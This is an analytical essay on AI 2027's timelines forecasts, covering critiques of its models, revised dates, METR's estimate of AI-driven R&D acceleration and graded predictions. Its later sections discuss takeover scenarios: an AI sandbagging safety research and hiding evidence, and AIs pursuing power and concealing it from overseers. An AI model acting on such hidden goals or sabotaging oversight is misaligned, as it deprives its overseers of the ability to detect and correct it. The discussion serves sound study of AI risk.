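The timelines supplement to *AI 2027* forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's programming 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The simpler of its two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a 40 to 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, and a similar chance that the doubling time would stay constant.

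In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reconstructed the model from its code. In the accelerating version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for *n* doublings is therefore

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an unlimited number of doublings takes no more than 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number, which has no meaning as a length of time.

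Nikola Jurkovic, who made the forecast with Lifland, thought a horizon of about a month and a half of work, or 250 hours, would be enough for a superhuman coder. Getting there from 15 minutes takes ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The accelerating version needs

45 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 29 months,

while steady doubling needs 45. Lifland set the bar at ten years of work, about 20,000 hours, which takes just over 16 doublings. That means 37 months in the accelerating version and 73 with steady doubling. Two forecasters who disagreed 80-fold about what a superhuman coder requires would thus differ by only eight months if they both accepted the accelerating curve.

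The starting point matters surprisingly little too. A Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and ran the simulation again. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Much of this follows from the formula. An AI starting at 15 nanoseconds needs 36 more doublings, but they add only about 15 months because the later ones are so short. The simulation's dates differ from the formula's because it uses many doubling times and adds a further speed-up from AI research. No useful program could have a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, yet the simulation's most likely date is still within about a year, so that date comes mainly from the assumed curve.

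### Titotal's other objections and the replies

Titotal acknowledged that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, but he thought the forecasters had given little reason to choose this one. They had also fixed the 10 percent reduction without allowing for any uncertainty about it. Their best argument was that long tasks resemble one another, so someone who can manage a month-long project may need few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two might require more. Titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which has far fewer long projects to learn from.

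They also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. This actually makes progress look faster than it is. If a company released an old model seven months after training it and a new one after only one month, the release dates are six months closer together than the dates when training finished.

The model then added the effect of AI on research to both versions, so even its "steady" curve bent upwards. When titotal ran the equation for this effect backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. But Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster. METR's data had 11 points, and titotal could fit two different curves to them about equally well. The time horizon became infinite by 2030 on one curve and was a few months in 2030 on the other.

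The forecasters preferred their second method. It started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, and added time for several remaining gaps. They had published a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use it. The forecasters had entered their own estimates of the date instead. Members of the AI Futures Project had also shared a graph of rising time horizons that didn't come from the model.

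Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, dropped the argument about release dates, and accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench. The group paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. Lifland still defended using judgement where data was lacking, and called the model the "least bad" one available. He thought the case for shrinking doublings was strongest at very long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten. His revised model, prepared before the critique appeared, gave medians of 2029 and 2030. Even with no built-in acceleration, he put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10 percent.

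Titotal's tests show that the calculations couldn't establish an early date, not that the date should be late. One reader suggested that the forecast was best read as the opinion of well-informed people who had found functions to match it. That opinion deserves some weight, though less than a measured trend. Another reader thought the model was mainly a way to check that the authors' general view didn't contradict known trends. He also pointed out that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and ready-made tests, so an AI that could do a year-long task of that kind might still be unable to run a research programme.

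### How the authors' dates moved

The model of December 2025 replaced both older methods. It still used time horizons to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be, but it simulated what happened afterwards in more detail. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues made their dates for the automated coder more than a year earlier. New models had kept up the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, also impressed him enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

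| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By August the group had come to distrust time horizons as a basis for the forecast, partly because nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives to human programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

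5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months,

or until May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date because it also lets AI accelerate the progress that produces better AI.

This calculation never reaches infinity, and unlike the curve of 2025 it depends heavily on its starting point. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present speed-up was 1.04, from a METR study whose results ranged from 1.04 to 1.2. Starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, estimated their own speed-up at about 4 on average, which gives autumn 2027. Kokotajlo thought they probably overestimated, as people often do when they judge their own productivity.

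The group also tried a forecast based on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the same people had chosen the uncertain numbers in each method, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. He also compared the pace of real events with *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that events were moving at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later 75 percent.

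The forecasters disagreed much more than the August medians suggest. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Lifland kept his forecast later than the forecasting model's partly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes, as the previous one had. The new version also accounted for the time a company needs to train an AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. All the dates were conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development.

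### The evidence of November 2026

Three months later, new evidence pointed to far more acceleration than the model had predicted. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of this acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

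The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

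Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. The figure corresponds to AI accounting for 80 percent of a doubling in the pace of progress, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. If the pace had increased only 1.4-fold in total, the same share would give about 1.3. A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress is much more than a 1.7-fold increase in programmers' output. If half of progress comes from computing power, as in *AI 2027*, algorithms must be improving 2.4 times faster (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7).

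In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at less than 4 percent. When the group kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure, the median date for AI able to replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The matching histories can't reliably give an exact month, because a result this unlikely under the model may mean that the model or the measurement is wrong. The group accepted that its model had been wrong, but couldn't say exactly why.

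The acceleration might also have been a one-off gain. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that it was getting the same benefit later. If so, each company sped up once, and the leading edge of AI as a whole didn't speed up twice. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but it attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI.

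Further evidence came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use it to set shared safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

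We would expect an acceleration that sharp if AI had begun to improve the basic method of building AI, but a backlog of research might also explain it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did the research at an ordinary pace, and the company then applied it all together, using computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks it should be the default until someone offers a better one.

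Lower loss doesn't translate directly into better research, either. Kaplan, who published a similar record for Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss isn't affected by the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of AI ability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

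### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Later in November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10 to 20 percent.

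Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about what Erdil called a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep finding better algorithms with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Each improvement speeds up the next until, say, ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil didn't think the evidence justified much confidence that the process would go that far, and his median for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected present weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

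Their estimates are close enough that they agreed on much else, including that the world needs a serious plan. A 20 percent chance of such an explosion within about two years would justify expensive precautions, so Erdil's doubts are much less reassuring than his 2040 date might suggest.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between them. He divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, this labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings made him think the first link was much stronger than he had believed and the third a little stronger, but changed his view of the second only slightly. Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. But a shortage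 of chips could still keep progress from accelerating beyond several times its present pace. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, and nobody could discover the value of these without more computing power. Davidson concluded that it "could still go either way".

### What would settle the dispute

Measurements over the next year should show whether AI's speed-up of research is a feedback loop or a one-off gain. Lifland and colleagues tried one calculation in which AI sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. The amount above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in those six months. If it kept growing at that rate, the speed-up would be nearly 10-fold by November 2027. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress will instead continue in a straight line at its new pace, and if gw is right, the fall in OpenAI's loss should slow once the company has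 used up its backlog. Two data points are too few to forecast a 10-fold speed-up, but the possible outcomes are far enough apart that even rough measurements would help distinguish them.

An AI company could test whether computing power is about to limit progress by giving similar research teams the same fixed amount of it and letting only some of them use its newest models. Faster progress alone wouldn't show this, because companies keep buying chips. If the advantage of the teams with the newest models kept growing with each release, Erdil would have less reason to doubt a software-only singularity. If it levelled off at two or three times the other teams' pace, Kokotajlo would have less reason to expect one. The teams would need to work on open-ended problems as well as tasks with automatic checks, and the company would need to show outsiders the results without redacting most of the evidence.

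Erdil's predictions for 2027 are less useful for deciding between his view and Kokotajlo's. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so these predictions could come true under either forecast.

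## How the dated predictions have fared

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT came out, and readers can now check nearly all of it. Most of its technical predictions came true, but most of its political ones didn't. *AI 2027* came out only 20 months ago. Its authors judged in August 2026 that events were moving at about three quarters of the story's pace, but by November AI was speeding up research more than it does at that point in the story.

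### The forecast of 2021

For 2022, Kokotajlo predicted chatbots that people enjoy but intellectuals dismiss as shallow. For 2023, he predicted training runs that would cost more than $100 million and bring in enough revenue to cover the expense. He also predicted that models would write notes to themselves as they worked, roughly as they now do when they reason step by step, and would later become parts of larger systems that act for their users. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, counts these technical forecasts as mostly correct. Nardo also counts two predictions for 2026 as mostly correct: that AI assistants would become established, and that chatbots would talk about their feelings while companies shaped what they said.

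Kokotajlo predicted some events but got their dates wrong. In the essay, the United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024, and AI first beats people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, as Alexander pointed out in *Introducing AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo's worst misses concerned politics and culture. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI persuasion that changed people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological zones. Nardo finds that the internet didn't split and that propaganda and persuasion fell short of the forecast. Kokotajlo graded himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and conceded that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

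*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 were totally correct, nine were ambiguous or partly correct, and seven were totally wrong. The totally correct predictions were seven of nine for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the count is rough and not wholly independent. Still, getting more than half right is impressive for a story whose author admitted making things up to fill in the detail.

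Kokotajlo could get much of this right by assuming that companies would keep spending more on the same kind of model. If a forecaster gets the growth rate of a steady trend wrong by a fifth, the predicted events still happen, only earlier or later. In a takeoff, a similar error can make the forecast wrong about whether they happen at all. Suppose again that each generation of AI does research 1.5 times as fast as the last. Progress accelerates if each generation takes 1.4 times as much work to build as the one before, but slows down if it takes 1.6 times as much. Nobody can measure this increase in work accurately enough to tell the two cases apart, and the 2021 essay ends before it matters.

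Nardo points out that, oddly, the forecast that looked further ahead was the more definite one. Kokotajlo wrote the first forecast alone for a weekend workshop, and it gave a single version of the next five years. *AI 2027* took a team months to write and looked only two years ahead, but it had two endings and came with broad ranges of dates. Nardo's explanation is that politics, economics and culture increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that forecasters are much worse at predicting them. The approach of a takeoff probably contributed too, since it makes even technical predictions less certain.

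### The authors' score for 2025

The AI Futures Project states that its goal in *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to grade the story as a forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo did so in February 2026 by turning each numerical prediction into a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as the story. For example, they had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace by simple proportion.

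Overall, they estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the story's pace. Some of the parts were much closer than others:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
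| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The total depends on how one weights the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and weighted each category equally, which gave figures between 58 and 66 percent. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, and most of those measures grew roughly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly preferred the lower figures, even though these made their own record look worse, because they were less sure of what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than of how much there would be.

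The same measurement can get different grades depending on which forecast it is compared with. The 80 percent time horizon for programming tasks grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives on the date given in the story. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph, which contained an error.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the most important prediction, AI's speed-up of research, had one of the worst grades, at 17 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the grade was low mostly because they had overestimated the initial speed-up. After they published the story, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI, and the two forecasters lowered their estimate for early 2025.

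A hypothetical example shows why this lowers the grade so much. Suppose the forecasters estimated that the speed-up was 1.3 in April 2025 and would be 1.5 by the end of the year. If it was actually 1.1 and rose to 1.3, it grew by the predicted 0.2, but comparing the final figure with the original starting estimate would show no progress. Second Thoughts corrected its article after the exchange. Its objection still has some merit, because a speed-up that starts lower takes longer to reach the levels that matter in the story.

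The story's takeoff lasts all of 2027. At 65 percent of the story's pace, it would run from late 2027 until mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 percent, using 75 percent in their calculations. They had removed old predictions from the evaluation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from that change. Removing old predictions makes sense for estimating the present pace, but a record of the story's accuracy should include them. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, although they thought AI had clearly become more prominent. They wondered whether they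 should have picked a different measure.

### Graders outside the project

*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) checked the AI 2027 scenario in July 2025, when only about 13 percent of the time leading up to its self-improving AI had elapsed. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) was more favourable in October, and judged that the predictions for August had come true about a month late. One of them was that AI agents would score 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62 percent at the end of September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70 percent a few days later.

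This review also gives Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified in August, where Lifland and Kokotajlo recorded 74.5 percent. The higher figure apparently comes from letting the model make many attempts at each problem and choose the best. Readers disagreed about whether that should count. One calculated that even with the higher figure, scores had risen by two points a month instead of the predicted three. Others pointed out that the prediction looked only a few months ahead, so even a firm sceptic would hardly have made a larger error.

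The early part of the *AI 2027* story was close to what other people who followed the field expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions that the AI Digest collected in a survey of forecasters. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81. The respondents also predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue. *AI 2027* likewise overestimated the benchmark score and underestimated revenue.

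Most forecasters have done worse since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it slightly. *AI 2027* looks good by comparison, because it was only a quarter too fast while most people's predictions were too slow.

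FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is by a forecaster whose team co-wrote the story's original timelines forecast and was its most cautious contributor. FutureSearch reviewed events in April 2026 and found many parallels with the story. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department starts contracting directly with OpenBrain in early 2026, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers. Like Agent-1 in the story, it had acquired this skill as a side effect of learning to write code. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, much as OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027.

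Other parallels are looser. In the story, OpenBrain pushes out employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing some of the Pentagon's demands, and a judge later blocked the order. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both cases. But OpenBrain and the government grow steadily closer in the story, and FutureSearch admits that OpenAI's relations with the Pentagon are a better match.

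People who reread a long story will always find passages that resemble the news, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it couldn't measure how many details were right. It moved its forecast for a superhuman coder by only a year because of the parallels, from 2032 to 2031.

It is safer to fix a list of predictions before checking them. A Hamburg-based specialist in introducing AI into organisations, who has no connection with its authors, keeps a list of 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. After about a year, 14 were confirmed, three were ahead of schedule, ten were on track and four were behind. Another 13 were only beginning to show, and nobody could test the remaining nine. So 27 of the 53 (51 percent) were on schedule or better. Excluding the last two groups, the figure is 27 of 31 (87 percent).

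AI agents gather the evidence for this list, and its owner approves each change. Dangers such as automated hacking have tended to come earlier than in the story, while benchmark scores and large training runs have come later. The owner checks the grades against Lifland and Kokotajlo's where possible, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than independent agreement would be.

### The story's 2026 and the real one

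In *AI 2027*, the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion by the end of 2026. By spring of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning about $60 billion a year, according to Second Thoughts, and Kokotajlo said that revenue had moved ahead of the story. Lifland thought valuations were about on schedule. In the story, the leading company is worth $1 trillion in April, and reporters were writing at the time that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion. The story's figure for December is $3 trillion, so the leader's value would have to triple in eight months to stay on schedule.

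Time horizons are harder to grade, but progress on this measure is probably behind the story. At the story's speed, the original model gives an 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated in the spring that Mythos had a horizon of about six hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take 4.3 doublings, or about one every two months. Kokotajlo's estimate at the time was one every four months.

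METR's usual tasks are too short to confirm this, since the longest takes a person about 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, retracts a prediction made less than two months earlier that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 programming tasks that take people more than eight hours. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, which would take one person weeks or months and suggest much longer horizons on some kinds of work.

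Writing a compiler is a classic exercise for computer science students, so the story's claim that AI can do everything taught in a computer science degree by late 2026 looks reasonable. Traders in Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* at one point gave the claim a 48 percent chance, perhaps partly because it is unclear what "everything" includes.

The story also has the job market for junior programmers in turmoil, the stock market up 30 percent in 2026 and 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington. None of these predictions is a good test of the scenario. "Turmoil" has no agreed measure. American share prices rose by nearly 30 percent in both 2013 and 2019, long before AI agents could have been the cause. The size of one march depends largely on its organisers.

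The biggest reversal was in the research speed-up. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to about 2.4 times for algorithms alone. By that estimate, the prediction, which had scored 17 percent in February, was five months ahead of schedule. AI had certainly improved in between, but a change this large also shows how little anyone knew about the speed-up in February.

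The new estimate rests on METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's preferred analysis found progress 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with automated research as a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

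Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then became more doubtful. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli thinks that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to the acceleration, and Anthropic would have to keep adding chips at the same rate to maintain its new pace.

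The story was much further off about training compute. Agent-1 takes about 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, whereas Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, less than a fortieth as many. Anthropic still kept up with much of the story's schedule. This affects the plot, because a shortage of chips holds DeepCent back until it steals Agent-2. Chips may matter less for training a strong model than the story assumes, although a company would still need huge numbers of them to run experiments and hundreds of thousands of copies of the model.

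The story also wrongly has China merging its leading AI projects in mid-2026. Nardo observes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. In August, Lifland and colleagues already counted the merger as a miss, along with the claim that OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. They doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had that level of security, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents. The story was more accurate about the gap between American and Chinese models. It has Chinese models about six months behind, and on a broad index of AI ability the real gap was about four months, though Lifland and colleagues thought that figure was probably too low.

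### What the early chapters can say about the later ones

A reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is "really two stories", one in which things go on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. A sceptic who commented on *Checking in on AI-2027* found nearly everything before 2027 believable and expected reality to diverge from the story only when Agent-2 makes human researchers dispensable. Successful predictions about 2025 and 2026 can't do much to settle a dispute if both sides expected them to come true.

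Suppose someone gives the takeover chapters a 10 percent chance of being broadly right. This person thinks that revenue as high as today's was 80 percent likely if they are right and 70 percent likely if they are wrong. Learning the revenue figures should then raise the 10 percent only to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 11 percent.

Several such successes would be stronger evidence than one, but only slightly if they all have the same cause, such as continued growth in spending on AI. Lifland expects some evidence that distinguishes the two views before AI matches human experts, but he worries that people will ignore it because none of it will be conclusive.

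The research speed-up is better evidence than revenue, because the story's takeoff can't happen without it. But Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI will automate that research, but think a lack of data will then hold AI back in other fields. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. Even if superintelligence arrives quickly, the race ending would follow only if it were misaligned.

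Some of the story's mistakes also bear on its ending. In *AI 2027*, one company is so far ahead that a vote by its Oversight Committee decides what happens to the most powerful AI. In early 2026, the top American companies were at most about two months apart, so if one of them shelved its best model, another would soon have something similar. Steven Veld's version, with several competing companies, therefore looks more realistic. Kokotajlo's record is also weakest on politics, and whether humanity survives in *AI 2027* depends on how two committee members vote.

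The year 2027 will provide stronger tests. In the story, AI makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast by June and 50 times as fast by September. A tenfold speed-up next summer would be very hard to explain without something like the story's feedback loop. If the speed-up is still only around two or three times in the autumn, that would be strong evidence against the story's schedule. Tadepalli's objection would be much weaker if AI improves as quickly at work that takes months to check, such as running a business or developing a drug.

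Another sign would be a company using its best model for research for many months before giving customers anything as good. When Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grades, one reader thought customers were getting the best coding agents after about a month. If that gap grew to half a year, outsiders would know as little about the leading systems as the public does in the story.

The takeover chapters depend on the AI systems' goals, and evidence about those will be harder to interpret. If a company discovered that its best model did most research well but deliberately did badly at the safety research that could expose it, as Agent-4 does, that would support the story more than any revenue figure could. Looking and finding nothing would be less informative, because in the story Agent-4 is careful to leave very little evidence.

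## Whether AI systems would want power and hide it

AI that speeds up its own development leads to a takeover only if it ends up with power that people can't take back. In the scenarios, this happens in four ways. Bostrom's AI has fixed long-term goals before it starts preparing in secret, and it pursues them to the end. Cotra's Alex has learned to seek reward and takes over when that becomes the best way to get more. Sable and Agent-4 have a messy mix of drives left over from training, and Agent-4 puts off deciding which of them it endorses. In Laine's story and in *Gradual Disempowerment*, no AI has to want power, because people hand it over to AI systems.

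Staying switched on and having money and computing power help with almost any long-term goal, so researchers call them instrumentally convergent goals. An AI that pursues them, whether as a means or for their own sake, has a reason to hide this from anyone who could shut it down. This reason doesn't apply to AIs without long-term goals, so a gradual handover can unfold without deception.

### The hypotheses behind Agent-3 and Agent-4

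*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a research supplement to *AI 2027*, sets out six hypotheses about what Agent-3 would want. Agent-3 understands instructions about as well as a smart person does, so misunderstandings wouldn't explain much bad behaviour. But OpenBrain devotes about 95 percent of its research effort and computing power for experiments to making the model more capable. Automated graders score almost all of the model's work, and the Spec matters in only a small part of its training.

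Agent-3 might follow the Spec even where breaking it would earn more reward. One objection is that training would keep adjusting the model until it broke the Spec in those cases. Agent-3 might instead follow its developers' intentions, even where they conflict with the wording of the Spec. It can tell what people intend, but hundreds of employees don't all intend the same thing, and the graders score it against the Spec.

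Agent-3 might also keep an unintended version of the rules. A rule against threatening users doesn't interfere with the model's other tasks, so it would probably survive training. A rule against helping with unethical schemes makes the model refuse work, so training would tend to weaken it. Kokotajlo also considers a rule to act in humanity's best interests. If Agent-3 concluded that humanity would be better off with slower AI progress, the staff would probably treat its complaints as a bug and keep training. Training therefore favours a model that believes its work is good for humanity.

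Agent-3 might instead want reward itself, or want to do whatever its training would have rewarded. If an AI understands its own situation, trying to get reward may be the surest way to get it. But Kokotajlo points out that few people are obsessed with their own brains' reward systems, drug addicts being the closest example. A careful company could also test whether Agent-3 has this goal by setting traps that actually reward something the Spec plainly forbids.

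Agent-3 might instead have goals that merely coincided with reward during training. In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a maze and always put the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went straight past it to the corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers couldn't tell from the scores which goal the network had learned. A more general AI might similarly end up with a drive to gather resources, or to raise any score that appears on its screen. The last hypothesis covers everything else, including roles absorbed from science fiction, conclusions the AI reaches through its own moral reasoning, and an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover.

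Three of the scenario's authors estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour:

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| By-products, including power and knowledge | 50% | 80% | 50% |
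| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to 260, 250 and 250 percent. Each sum is the expected number of hypotheses that hold, so each forecaster expects two or three kinds of goal to matter at once. They disagree a great deal about which ones. For example, Kokotajlo thinks reward is ten times as likely to be important as Larsen does.

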